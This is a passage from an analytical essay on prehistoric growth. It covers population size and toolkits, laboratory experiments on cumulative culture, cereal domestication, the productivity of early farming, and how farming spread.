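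*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) objects that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best practitioner. If everyone copied only their parents, the size of the group would make no difference. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper had covered cases where people copy the best practitioner only some of the time. Skills then change more slowly, but the minimum group size is the same. They also cite evidence that foragers learn first from their parents and later from others who are more successful. This seems a good answer, though *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) separately objects that the model works only if the best practitioners are implausibly skilled.

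Vaesen and colleagues' archaeological objection is harder to answer. They say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end. Tasmanians went on making baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which took more skill. If a shortage of good teachers caused the loss, the harder skills should have been lost first. Henrich and colleagues deferred discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on this one case.

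Henrich argues against the idea that Tasmanians stopped using some tools because they no longer needed them. He compares them with the Fuegians, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place and used bows, fishing lines, barbed spears and sewn clothing. So climate does not explain why Tasmanians had so few tools, whether they lost the missing ones or never had them. There were at least twice as many Fuegians, and they had contact with peoples to the north.

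But the Tasmanians' smaller toolkit did not clearly mean a sparser population. Henrich uses an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, or 0.059 people per square kilometre. Kremer's figure for Australia is 0.026, or 0.052 if half the continent is left out as empty desert. Tasmanians seem to have lived about as densely as mainlanders, who had many times as many kinds of tool. Tasmania's better rainfall may have made up for what its people lacked, and Kremer's figure for Australia is another low estimate. Even so, the comparison makes it harder to infer population from the number of tools, or the reverse.

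### Toolkits and population size

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, found that Pacific islands with more people had more kinds of tool, and more complex ones. They compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island groups around the time of early European contact, counting the number of tools and working parts. The writer Matt Ridley explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a baited bamboo crab trap as 16.

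Studies of foragers mostly find no such link between population size and the complexity of tools. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population against at least one other explanation. Two supported an effect of population, one by Kline and Boyd and the other covering 45 small-scale farming and herding societies. The other six did not, and four of these found that only environmental risk mattered. According to this explanation, people make more elaborate tools where a failed hunt or harvest is more dangerous. *Tool use as adaptation* describes one such result, in which North American foragers between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries had richer toolkits in riskier environments.

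A count of six to two overstates the case against population. The four studies that favored risk all came from Mark Collard, a co-author of the critique, and his collaborators, so they are not fully independent. Henrich and colleagues also argue that these studies measured the wrong thing. The theory is about how many people share information. On a continent, a small band may learn from neighbours hundreds of kilometres away, so its own size would be a poor measure of that number. Pacific islands provide a better test because the sea limits contact, although islanders did trade and travel.

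*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard and colleagues, 2013), a study of farmers and herders, supports the population theory. Larger societies had more tools and more tool parts, even after allowing for environmental risk. Most of these societies did not live on remote islands, so poor data on contact cannot fully explain why the forager studies found nothing. Population may matter more among farmers. Vaesen and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that larger societies have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith can master harder techniques than someone who also has to farm, even if only a few people in the society know how to work iron.

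The Pacific data are also open to dispute. Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, analysed evidence from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania and found no effect of population size. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that the pattern of contact between groups matters more than their total size. If so, two peoples of the same size could accumulate knowledge at very different rates.

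The correlation in Oceania could also run in the opposite direction, because islanders with better fishing gear could feed more people. That would weaken the evidence for Henrich's theory but support the claim that knowledge raised population. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, expect both effects at once, as Kremer does. A single survey of islands at the time of European contact cannot separate the two effects. The correlation could also arise because larger islands have more land to feed people and may have more kinds of fish to catch.

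## Laboratory experiments on how know-how accumulates

Laboratory experiments, unlike surveys of real islands, let psychologists choose how many people each participant learns from and then measure how well participants preserve and improve a technique. Most of these experiments use one of two designs.

In a transmission chain, each participant sees what the previous one did, tries the same task and passes the result on, so each person represents a generation. In some chains several people work at once, and a newcomer regularly replaces the longest-serving member. Caldwell and Millen (2010), in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, describe their earlier experiment with 20 chains of ten people. Participants in half of the chains made paper aeroplanes designed to fly as far as possible, and those in the other half built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. Later participants did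 better than earlier ones at both tasks. In the other design, groups work on the same problem over many rounds, and the researchers vary the size of the groups or who can see whose work.

Copying along a chain can also remove useless steps. Young children who watch an adult get a reward out of a device will copy even the adult's pointless actions. But when Flynn tested eight chains of five or six children in 2008, most chains had dropped the pointless actions by the end. Dropping steps that look pointless is useful for opening a device but could be dangerous for a recipe like the one for nardoo, where one of those steps may remove poison.

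### How many people to learn from

In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and colleagues used a computer game in which players saw how to make a simple virtual arrowhead and a more complex fishing net, then chose which to make. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male students played 15 rounds in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. In larger groups, tools were more likely to improve and less likely to get worse, and both kinds were more likely to stay in use. Groups of 8 and 16 did about equally well.

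In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. In *Derex et al. reply*, Derex (2014) estimated that each player had a 20% chance of making the net in the last round. The chance that nobody in a group of n people makes it is then 0.8^n, which is 64% for a pair but less than 3% for a group of 16. The results were close to this prediction. Individuals in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference could have been due to chance.

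I think this reply succeeds, but it also shows that larger groups kept the net mainly because they had more people who might make it. Having more potential makers matters more for a technique's survival than for output. A village where one household in five makes nets will not forget how to make them, but its catch depends on how many households use them.

In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment along with 20 others, and in this one they again found the main result, a significant benefit from larger groups.

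Chain experiments have produced more mixed results. In 2014 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues asked participants to learn image editing or how to tie complicated knots. In some chains each newcomer learned from one predecessor, while in others five newcomers at a time could learn from any of five predecessors. Skills accumulated much better when newcomers had five predecessors to copy, according to the review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, from the same year, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people in ten chains work on jigsaw puzzles. Performance improved over the generations when people could see three predecessors' attempts, but not when they could see only one.

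Caldwell and Millen found no such benefit when they let makers of paper aeroplanes learn from one, two or three models. But everyone had the same total time to look, so people with more models had less time for each. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, removed this problem in an experiment with 543 students. Over eight generations, flight distance increased by 1.21 metres when each student saw one earlier plane. It did not improve significantly when students saw two or four, even though the best of those planes was usually better than a single plane would have been. These students' planes also looked less like the ones they had seen, which Fay and colleagues attribute to the limits of working memory.

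Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, object that the students could not choose whom to learn from, because they had to study each plane for a minute and a half, including the bad ones. Henrich's model relies on learners picking out the most skilled person, and this experiment made that harder. Muthukrishna's participants knew how well each predecessor had done and mostly copied the best. Having more people to learn from therefore seems to help when learners can tell who is good and concentrate on that person. This limits the finding, since it may be hard to tell whether a neighbour is a better farmer or just has better soil.

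Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments that support an effect of group size and two that do not. Both had worked on supportive experiments, so the replication by Camerer's team is more persuasive than their count. They also concede that most of the supportive experiments do not closely match Henrich's model. Participants could often combine what several people had done, while learners in the model copy only one person.

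Fay also found that students who worked alone and folded eight planes in a row improved by 1.38 metres, about as much as the chains with one model. These chains therefore achieved no more than one person could alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the chains, because each student in a chain folded only one plane and so had much less practice.

### Groups that are only partly connected

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested whether groups do best when everyone can see everyone else's work. In a game about finding a remedy for a virus, players started with six ingredients and combined them in threes, which allowed 56 combinations. Every combination earned a score, and two also unlocked a new ingredient, one starting a path of discoveries called A and the other a path called B. After the third discovery on either path, players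 could make further progress only by combining ingredients from both.

Each group had six players, and each player had 72 trials. After every trial, players in fully connected groups saw what all five others had made. Players in partly connected groups worked in pairs, and in the second half of the game a member of one pair occasionally visited another pair. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups reached the third discovery on both paths, and all seven then combined the two. No fully connected group did so.

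Fully connected groups led early on, but on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 trials. Everyone had copied the most successful player and ended up on the same path. By then, the first steps on the other path earned less than what players already had, so nobody took them.

In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) see something similar in the history of cars. More than a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric. They largely disappeared after Henry Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, and for a century manufacturers mostly improved petrol cars instead.

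Derex and Boyd designed the game to make progress depend on combining two paths, so it cannot show how often real invention works that way. They also made copying effortless. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups risk losing skills, as may have happened in Tasmania, so the best amount of contact is probably between isolation and full contact. Still, the experiment is some evidence against Kremer's simplest model, in which progress depends only on the number of people. All the groups had six members, but their results depended on who could see whose work. Contact between peoples who had long been separate could therefore speed up progress without population growth.

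### Improvement without understanding

If techniques improve only when people understand them, the recipes people relied on before science could hardly have driven growth. In 2019, Derex and another team tested whether improvement requires understanding, in an experiment with 140 students in Lille, France, and an unfamiliar kind of wheel.

The wheel rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. It had four spokes, each with a weight that the students could put in any of 12 positions, giving 12^4 = 20,736 possible arrangements. A wheel speeds up more easily if its weights are close to the axle. It also gets a better start if its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the downhill side. These two aims conflict because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to turn.

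The students worked in chains of five, and each student had five attempts. Everyone after the first student saw the previous one's last two arrangements and how fast the wheel had rolled with each. Their pay depended partly on how well the next student did, so they had a reason to pass on good arrangements. After their attempts, they predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

In the 14 chains in which students passed on only arrangements, the wheel took about 29 seconds to cover a metre on the first student's last attempt and about 25 seconds on the fifth student's. The best possible time was about 23 seconds. But the students' understanding did not improve. The average test score was 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth, when guessing would have given 3.3.

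In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles, and 18 received an irrelevant one. Students who inherited half of the explanation tried a narrower range of wheels. They did better on test questions about that half and worse on questions about the other.

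"Without understanding" needs qualification. A chain had 25 attempts at a problem with more than 20,000 possible arrangements, and the students did not choose at random. They tended to place the centre of mass in roughly the right area from the start, so they had useful intuitions, perhaps from handling other objects or from school. The experiment shows that a technique can improve without people understanding it any better, but not that people can make progress with no understanding at all.

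Two later teams repeated the experiment with changes and came to different conclusions about understanding. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak's team in Lyon used a longer test and found that understanding improved along with the wheel. Its follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, argues that people use reasoning to reconstruct good designs rather than just copying them blindly.

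In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran 18 chains with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels got faster again, and scores on the Lille test rose only slightly. But the written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Test scores were related neither to the theories nor to wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed because it asked the students to compare pairs of wheels, when they had practised building them.

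This criticism has some force, but the Lille test did measure something, since scores changed in the expected direction when students inherited half of the explanation. The Gothenburg theories are not a clean measure of understanding either, because each student could read the previous one's theory and good theories could have survived by being copied, as good wheels did. Practice with the wheel probably taught people something about why it worked, but the Lille result still shows that the wheel could improve without their learning this.

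That makes it plausible that bows, boats and recipes improved long before anyone could explain them, but it does not show that such progress could continue indefinitely. The students could only move four weights on a wheel that somebody else had designed, and they had almost reached the limit after five generations. Mokyr's argument that growth cannot last without an understanding of why techniques work is about what happens after such a limit is reached. Written theories did not help the students, but this is weak evidence against him because the theories were short guesses based on a few attempts, and nobody had tested them the way scientists test theories.

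### What people have to see

Copying without understanding works only if learners can see enough to copy. Caldwell and Millen had found earlier that paper aeroplanes improved over generations of participants even when people saw only the finished planes and how far they flew. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, an experiment with basket making, also found that teaching was helpful but not essential, since people could work out a good deal from a finished basket.

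Helen Wasielewski obtained a different result with a harder task, building devices from reed and clay to support weight. Groups kept improving only if their members could watch others at work, not if they saw just the finished devices. The difference probably depends on how much people can learn from an object about how it was made. Someone can unfold a paper plane to see how it was folded, but can learn little about the furnace from a finished iron blade. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such experiments, skills accumulate more readily when people can use teaching or language.

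This could help explain why some techniques spread much more slowly than the goods made with them. Traders can carry a blade across a continent in a few years, while the skill to make it may spread only when smiths move or take apprentices.

### From students to societies

The experiments give good reason to think that know-how can accumulate through selective copying. They don't show how fast it accumulated in the past, partly because the laboratory makes learning unusually easy. The students in Lille knew that the wheel could be improved, were paid to improve it, and saw its exact speed after every attempt. A farmer who tries a new way of sowing gets one result a year, and the weather may have affected it more than the sowing did, so it could take decades to discover an improvement that a student would notice in a minute.

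The participants also differed from the people whose history the experiments are supposed to explain. Högberg and colleagues point out that everyone in the wheel experiments had a Western education and used a computer to choose where the weights went. In Gothenburg, many participants did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them. Hunters who make bows have handled the materials since childhood, so they should be better at judging changes, but mistakes have much worse consequences for them.

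Of the experimental results, the effect of group size matters most for theories of growth, but it is among the hardest to extrapolate. In Kremer's simplest model, the rate of progress doubles whenever the population doubles, even at billions of people. Derex's groups had at most 16 members, and going from 8 to 16 made little difference. That looks more like the weak effect of population in Henrich's model, though a 15-round game with two tools may have left the larger groups little room to do better.

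These experiments support part of the claim that knowledge drove early growth, by showing that people could have kept improving their techniques without science. The claim also depends on how much those improvements raised output. None of the experiments measured whether a better technique produced more food or allowed a population to grow, so researchers need evidence from real crops, animals and harvests.

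## The domestication of plants and animals

The domestication of cereals is among the best-documented cases of a new technique that fed more people, because charred grains and ears can survive for thousands of years and archaeologists can usually tell a wild plant from a crop. *Spread of the cycles* puts the number of independent origins of farming at six to ten or more, and the evidence is fullest for wheat and barley in southwest Asia. Much of the improvement was in the plants themselves and apparently unplanned, so it is hard to decide how much of it to attribute to knowledge.

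### From wild grass to crop

People gathered wild cereals long before they farmed. At Ohalo II in Israel, they collected wheat, barley and oats about 23,000 years ago. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* suggests that they also tried small-scale cultivation, partly because the site contains many seeds of plants that now grow as weeds in fields. The economist Samuel Bowles and the archaeologist Amy Bogaard reject this in *Can Marshall plus Malthus explain the evolution of ancient societies* (2023), because the weeds at Ohalo II resemble those that grow among wild cereals on untilled land. About 14,000 years ago, people at Jeftelik in Syria cut some wild cereals with sickles, but *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* concludes that sickle harvesting was a minor part of their plant gathering. They could also have plucked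 the ears, uprooted the plants or beaten the seed heads into containers.

The ear of a wild cereal shatters when it ripens, so the grains fall to the ground and can sprout. In a few plants, a mutation in one of two genes, *BTR1* or *BTR2*, keeps the ear in one piece. These plants do badly in the wild because their seeds stay on the stalk, but they have an advantage when a farmer cuts ripe ears and sows part of the harvest. The shattering plants have dropped many of their grains by harvest time, so a disproportionate share of the harvested seed comes from intact ears, and the next year's field has slightly more plants of that kind. After enough harvests, nearly every ear holds its seed, and the plant depends on people to thresh and sow it.

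This works only if people sow what they harvest. If gatherers eat everything they cut, the next crop grows from the grains that fell. How they harvest matters too, because beating ripe heads over a basket mostly collects grain that comes loose easily.

*Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the domestication of barley and emmer wheat at Sharara and el-Hemmeh, two sites in southern Jordan. Wild ears shatter by themselves and leave smooth scars where their segments part, while domesticated ears stay intact until threshing, which leaves rough scars. Both cereals were still wild at the two sites between about 9400 and 8700 BC, but were domesticated at el-Hemmeh by 7500 to 7000 BC. Weeds from the earlier period indicate that people did not till the soil every year, though they may have protected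 wild stands from grazing animals and occasionally resown them.

At el-Hemmeh, wild barley grains from the earlier period averaged 2.40 millimetres across and domesticated grains from the later one averaged 2.47, a small difference given that archaeologists have often treated large grains as another sign of farming. Carbon isotopes in the grains, which indicate how much water a plant had while its grain was forming, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in size. Some of the large early grains therefore probably came from plants that happened to grow in wetter soil. A farmer who carried such grains to drier land would have harvested small ones again, because size gained from extra water is not inherited.

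### How long it took and what people intended

Estimates of how long this took depend on when farming began. *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* says intact ears and larger grains evolved in wheat and barley over 3,000 to 4,000 years, starting in the tenth millennium BC. Bowles and Bogaard put the first annual tillage after about 8500 BC. Intact ears became dominant at sites across the region between 7500 and 6300 BC, so by their dating the change took roughly 1,000 to 2,000 years. Whitlam's team also found no early tillage, but Bogaard was on that team, so this is not fully independent support.

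Rice seems to have changed slowly as well. According to *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice*, most of the rice grown at Tianluoshan, in the Lower Yangtze valley, kept its seed on the plant when ripe by 7,000 years ago. The two main types of Asian rice share one of the mutations that reduce shattering, so it probably arose before they separated. A genetic estimate places domestication between 13,500 and 8,200 years ago, but that range is too wide to show much about how fast it happened.

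A rough calculation shows how weak the selection must have been. Suppose one wheat plant in a hundred holds its seed at first, and 99 in a hundred do at the end. The ratio of plants that hold their seed to plants that shed it has then risen about 9,800-fold. If this took 1,500 harvests, the ratio rose by an average of 0.6% per harvest, and if it took 3,000, by 0.3%. No farmer could have noticed such a change. Wheat and barley mostly fertilise themselves, so anyone who deliberately sowed grain only from intact ears could have had a field of them within a few years.

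The first farmers therefore probably did not set out to breed a plant that held its seed. Some of their practices may even have slowed the change. Some archaeologists think people at el-Hemmeh cut barley while it was still green, which saves grain that would otherwise fall but also removes the advantage of plants that hold their seed. Sowing grain from wild stands after a bad year would also have undone some of the change.

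*When half is more than the whole* cautions that the slowly rising share of intact ears does not by itself prove that domestication was slow. For example, a village that grew one kind of wheat and gathered another would leave a mixture of both. If domestication was faster, people could have played a more deliberate part in it. Even if it was slow, they may have done so later. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* reports that the grains of Chinese millets kept getting bigger between 4000 and 2000 BC, and suggests that deliberate selection may have contributed.

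### Seeds as innovations

Hanson argues that better seeds were worth more than better tools because they could open up whole territories. His argument doesn't require farmers to have understood what they were doing. He is less sure, on Overcoming Bias, that the density of farming villages or long-distance trade was important, because some foragers had already lived close together at rich fisheries, and some had traded over long distances, without a similar jump in growth.

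In *The Third Check* (2025), the economic historian Robert Allen provides something close to a test by calculating how many people a village on the Jazira, a dry steppe in northern Mesopotamia, could have fed with different techniques. He uses experimental, historical and ethnographic evidence on how much work each kind of food takes.

| Technique on the steppe | Farms the village could support |
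|---|---|
| Hoes and wild seed | 0 |
| Hoes and domesticated seed | 74 |
| Ploughs, oxen and domesticated seed | 216 |

A family farming the steppe with wild seed could not have grown the 2,100 calories per person per day that Allen takes as subsistence, but with domesticated seed it could have, and the village would have grown to 333 people. Hanson's argument predicts this result, which also fits the archaeological evidence that settlement spread from the wetter Fertile Crescent across Mesopotamia and Anatolia after people had domesticated crops. But the result is a calculation, and nobody has observed people trying and failing to farm the steppe with wild seed.

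The plough, in the last row, complicates the comparison between seeds and tools. It added 142 farms, almost twice as many as the seed had made possible, but it was useful only to people who already had the seed. It also needed oxen to pull it, and cattle are a product of domestication, so even this tool depended partly on a change in another species.

Domesticated animals also have features of both capital and knowledge. An ox can pull only one plough at a time, so a village needs ten teams to work ten ploughs at once. But any number of villages can share the knowledge-like part, which is the breed's inherited traits that make cattle strong and manageable. A breed spreads more slowly than a grain, because a cow usually has one calf a year, while a sack of barley can yield several sacks at the next harvest.

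It is harder to say whether a seed's genome counts as knowledge. Farmers can copy and share it like a recipe. But leafcutter ants grow a fungus that has evolved to depend on them, and few biologists would say that the ants know how to breed fungi. Crop evolution also did not depend on the number of inventors in the way Kremer's model requires. More farmers would have sped it up even if none of them had a new idea, because larger fields contain more mutant plants.

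It seems best to treat the domesticated seed as a joint product of nature and people, since its mutations arose naturally and spread in conditions that people created. Hanson is right that this gave later farmers more usable information than their ancestors had. But if we credit all of that information to human learning, we have to count as learning a change that probably nobody noticed.

### Less food for an hour's work

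The first farmers probably got less food for their effort than foragers did, although one would expect them to have got more if farming had simply been a better technique. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, compared five forager populations with 15 groups of farmers who used hand tools. He counted the work of processing food as well as getting it, and allowed for grain that farmers lost in storage or had to keep for seed. The foragers averaged 1,662 calories per hour and the farmers 1,041, or 63% as much.

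Adjusting further for risk and delay lowers the farmers' figure to 58%. People who live on one or two crops are more likely to have a bad year than people who eat many wild species, and farmers wait months for the food they work for. Bowles and Bogaard also report Allen's separate estimate that gathering the wild grasses of the Fertile Crescent gave 1,088 calories per hour, while sowing and harvesting the same grasses gave 677.

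Bowles had to use data on recent peoples, but most of the resulting biases make early farming look more productive than it was. Recent farmers had metal tools and crops that people had been improving for thousands of years. About 76% of a harvest of modern einkorn wheat is edible, compared with 46% in a wild stand. Recent foragers mostly live on land that farmers did not want. However, the first farmers had more land than recent farmers, so Bowles raised the farmers' returns by 8%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the data cover only five forager groups, which differ a great deal, but the data make it unlikely that early farming was much more productive per hour than foraging.

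Farming nevertheless produced much more food per hectare, which in a Malthusian economy allows a larger population. Farming could therefore raise total output even while each person worked harder for a meal. Many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than foragers, though Bowles and Bogaard note that this was not true everywhere.

People could still have had good reason to farm a little. Suppose foragers got 1,600 calories per hour on average but only 800 in the last hour of the day, when they collected small, tough seeds. They would have done better to spend that hour growing barley if it returned 1,000 calories. This cannot explain why people eventually farmed nearly full time, because that would have meant giving up even the most rewarding foraging. *Spread of the cycles* also notes that some peoples went back to foraging.

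Bowles suggests that farming spread because of its effects on whole groups. Settled women could have more children because they did not have to carry small ones between camps. Farmers also had a reason to arm themselves, since their stores and livestock were worth stealing, and they had enough people to push their neighbours out. On this account, farming could have spread even if no forager thought it was a better way to live.

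### What had to travel with the seed

A farmer needs seed, has to know when to sow and how to keep grain dry, and must save some grain for next year even when the family is hungry. The foragers who first took up farming probably knew much of this already, since they depended on their knowledge of wild plants. They may have found it harder to establish rules about who owned the harvest.

Bowles and Bogaard give the example of two Batek men, foragers in Malaysia about half a century ago, who found cultivated rice nearby and planted some. Other Batek harvested the crop. The Batek customarily shared any large quantity of food with the whole camp, so the two men felt obliged to share the rice and gave up farming. They had the seed and could grow it, but they had no way to keep the harvest for themselves.

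Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi built a model in which farming and private property develop together. According to the Santa Fe Institute, farmers' crops, houses and animals were easier to mark out and defend than the wild resources foragers relied on. Farming therefore made property rights workable, which in turn made farming worthwhile. The archaeology fits the model reasonably well. In southwest Asia, storage inside individual houses appeared at around the same time as annual cultivation, though the timing doesn't show which encouraged the other.

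Private ownership of land may not have been necessary. Allen describes villages in imperial Russia and the Middle East that owned land in common and periodically reassigned the plots, but let each family harvest what it had planted. The Batek lacked this narrower rule about the harvest. Such a rule can spread by copying, as a technique can, but it works only if the neighbours follow it too. A family that can adopt a new hoe by itself still needs the camp's consent to change who may eat the rice.

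### Climate as a trigger

People with modern bodies lived for almost 200,000 years before anyone farmed. Then, according to Matranga's 2024 paper *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, at least seven populations without known contact began farming between about 12,000 and 5,000 years ago. If a lack of ideas had been the only obstacle, they would all have had to overcome it within the same few per cent of human history. A worldwide change in climate seems a more likely explanation for the timing.

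In 2001 Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger proposed that farming was impossible during the last ice age because the climate was too unstable, and that the warmer, wetter and steadier Holocene made it practical. Unstable weather is harder on farmers, who have already planted their fields, than on foragers, who can move. Bowles and Bogaard report that between 40,000 and 15,000 years ago, the difference between the warmest and coldest average temperatures within a century was typically 2.15°C, compared with 0.84°C in the Holocene.

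The economists Gregory Dow and Clyde Reed think that people in southwest Asia began farming because the climate worsened. In their account, a cold, dry period called the Younger Dryas, from about 13,000 to 11,600 years ago, forced foragers to crowd into the few places with enough water. Wild food there became scarce, so some people began to sow crops. They became better farmers with practice, and by the time the climate improved, it was no longer worth going back to foraging.

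Bowles and Bogaard object that the first good evidence of annual tillage comes more than a thousand years after the Younger Dryas. The case for earlier cultivation rests heavily on weeds from one Syrian site, Abu Hureyra, and people there may have gathered those plants as food. Bowles and Bogaard also doubt that practice could have improved farming so quickly, since even recent hand farmers get less food per hour than foragers. These are strong objections to the idea that a bad climate triggered farming. The delay is less of a problem for Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, because a favourable climate allows farming without forcing anyone to begin at once.

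Matranga argues that farming began mainly because changes in the Earth's orbit made summers and winters more different. Foragers then had plenty of food for part of the year and little for the rest. They solved this problem by storing food, but then had to stay near their stores. Settled people who handled seeds every year were more likely to discover farming.

His model has a hill and a valley. The hill provides 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ measures how seasonal the climate is. The valley provides nothing in July but γ more than the hill in December. Nomads move between the two. Settlers stay on the hill, store the surplus and eat 1 unit in each month. People value regular meals, so Matranga measures well-being by adding the logarithms of what they eat in the two months. They prefer to settle if

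(1 + σ)(1 − σ + γ) < 1

If γ is 0.2 and σ is 0.6, nomads eat 1.6 units in July and 0.6 in December. The product of these two amounts is 0.96, which is less than 1, so they would rather settle, even though their total would fall from 2.2 units to 2. This could explain why people accepted a way of life that gave them less food.

Matranga finds that places where the temperature difference between summer and winter was 8°C larger adopted farming about 1,000 years earlier on average. His theory has an advantage over explanations based on warmth alone, because parts of the tropics were warm throughout the ice age and nobody farmed there. However, most places got farming from their neighbours, so the adoption dates are not independent. Seven inventions of farming are also a small sample.

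Climate can explain when farming began without explaining what people did next. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* (Dow and Reed, 2008) models the roles of both climate and learning. In the model, each generation copies its parents' techniques with occasional errors and keeps the best versions. Techniques for familiar foods improve until there is little left to discover, while techniques for foods that nobody eats do not improve. A change in climate can lead people to try a neglected food, and they then begin improving their techniques for it.

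In this model, people learn a lot, but only in bursts, and climate determines when the bursts come. Dow and Reed support it with regional studies in which forager populations mostly stayed level or followed the climate. Zahid and colleagues later found steady growth in forager populations in Wyoming and Colorado, which fits the model less well. But the model explains how foragers could know a lot about cereals for 10,000 years without becoming farmers.

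### How farming spread

Farming could spread when foragers learned it from their neighbours or when farmers moved and had children. Ancient DNA can distinguish between these because migrants bring their genes with them. For example, farming reached the southern edge of Scandinavia around 5200 BC and then advanced no further for more than a thousand years, although foragers there had contact with farmers. After about 4000 BC it spread quickly as far as central Sweden, and DNA indicates that migrating farmers brought it.

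The Danish foragers therefore probably knew about farming for centuries without taking it up on a large scale. Something other than ignorance held them back, perhaps good fishing, unsuitable crops or customs like those of the Batek.

Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, modelled this process in Denmark, eastern Iberia and the Japanese island of Kyushu. They adapted equations that ecologists use for competing species. If H is the number of foragers and F the number of farmers, the yearly changes are:

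change in H = g₁H(1 − H/K₁) − d₁HF

change in F = g₂F(1 − F/K₂) + a(d₁HF) − d₂HF

The first term in each line is a group's own growth, which slows as the group approaches K, the largest population its way of life can support. For farmers, this term also includes migrants from outside. The terms with HF are losses from contact between the groups, through violence, disease or people leaving the region. A share *a* of these lost foragers become farmers. The team simulated many histories and kept those that best matched the radiocarbon dates.

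| Region | Years until farmers outnumbered foragers | Years until foragers disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 | 341 |
| Kyushu | 417 | 523 |
| Denmark | 458 | 735 |

These are averages, and in more than half of the Danish simulations some foragers remained at the end of the period. In Iberia and Denmark, the number of farmers grew so fast that Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues think migrants must have kept arriving. Growth was slower in Kyushu, partly because soils in the south of the island were less suitable for irrigated rice, which limited where farmers could make use of the crop.

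The model cannot show that migration mattered more than learning. The team assumed from the start that *a* was at most 30%, so it never tested a history in which most of the lost foragers became farmers. It also held the climate constant and considered only outcomes in which the farmers survived. It had between 58 and 102 dates per region. The main evidence for migration is the DNA.

If farming spread mostly because farmers themselves moved, knowledge of it spread mainly because the people who had it multiplied. Foragers could in principle have copied all of that knowledge, since ideas are nonrival, but farmers' children seem to have inherited much of the benefit, along with the land.

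### The exchange of crops after 1492

The voyages after 1492 come closer to a test of what crops can do by themselves. Farmers in the Americas had domesticated maize, potatoes and cassava, and those in the Old World had domesticated wheat, rice and cattle. Both had been improving their species for thousands of years before ships connected them. European and Chinese farmers could then plant crops that nobody in the Old World had helped to create.

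The effect of new crops is easier to isolate in the Old World than in the Americas, where European diseases killed a large part of the population and settlers brought their tools and laws along with their wheat. American crops mostly reached Europe and Asia without American farmers. If population then grew faster where the new crops did well than in similar places where they did badly, the crops were probably responsible. The economists Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian used this approach to estimate how much the potato contributed to population growth in the Old World.

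A comparison of this kind measures the value of a crop together with whatever instructions came with it, and those could be incomplete. Cooks in Mexico and Central America boiled maize with lime or ash, which makes its niacin, a vitamin, available to the body. Europeans adopted maize without this method. They could grow it successfully for generations without knowing what was missing, but many poor people who ate little else developed pellagra, a deficiency disease that can kill.

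The potato's contribution is partly biology and partly knowledge. Its ability to store starch underground in a cool climate evolved naturally. But wild potatoes are mostly small, bitter and often poisonous. Andean farmers selected better ones over many generations, and Europeans received these improved potatoes ready to plant. The improvements count as knowledge if inherited information in a crop does, and they support Hanson's claim that a single new plant can be worth more than many better tools.

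It also shows that population growth in one region need not reflect learning there. European farmers had to learn how to grow the potato, but that was a small task compared with domesticating it. A measure such as Kremer's or DeLong's would count the extra people as technical progress in Europe after 1492, although most of the crop's development had taken place in the Andes long before, through farmers' work and changes in the plants.

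## Comparisons among farming societies

The potato let European farmers feed more people. In a Malthusian economy, any better technique should likewise increase the population, so societies with better techniques should have been more densely populated than others, but not much richer. Ashraf and Galor tested this by comparing up to 147 countries, defined by their modern borders, in the years 1, 1000 and 1500.

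### Denser but hardly richer

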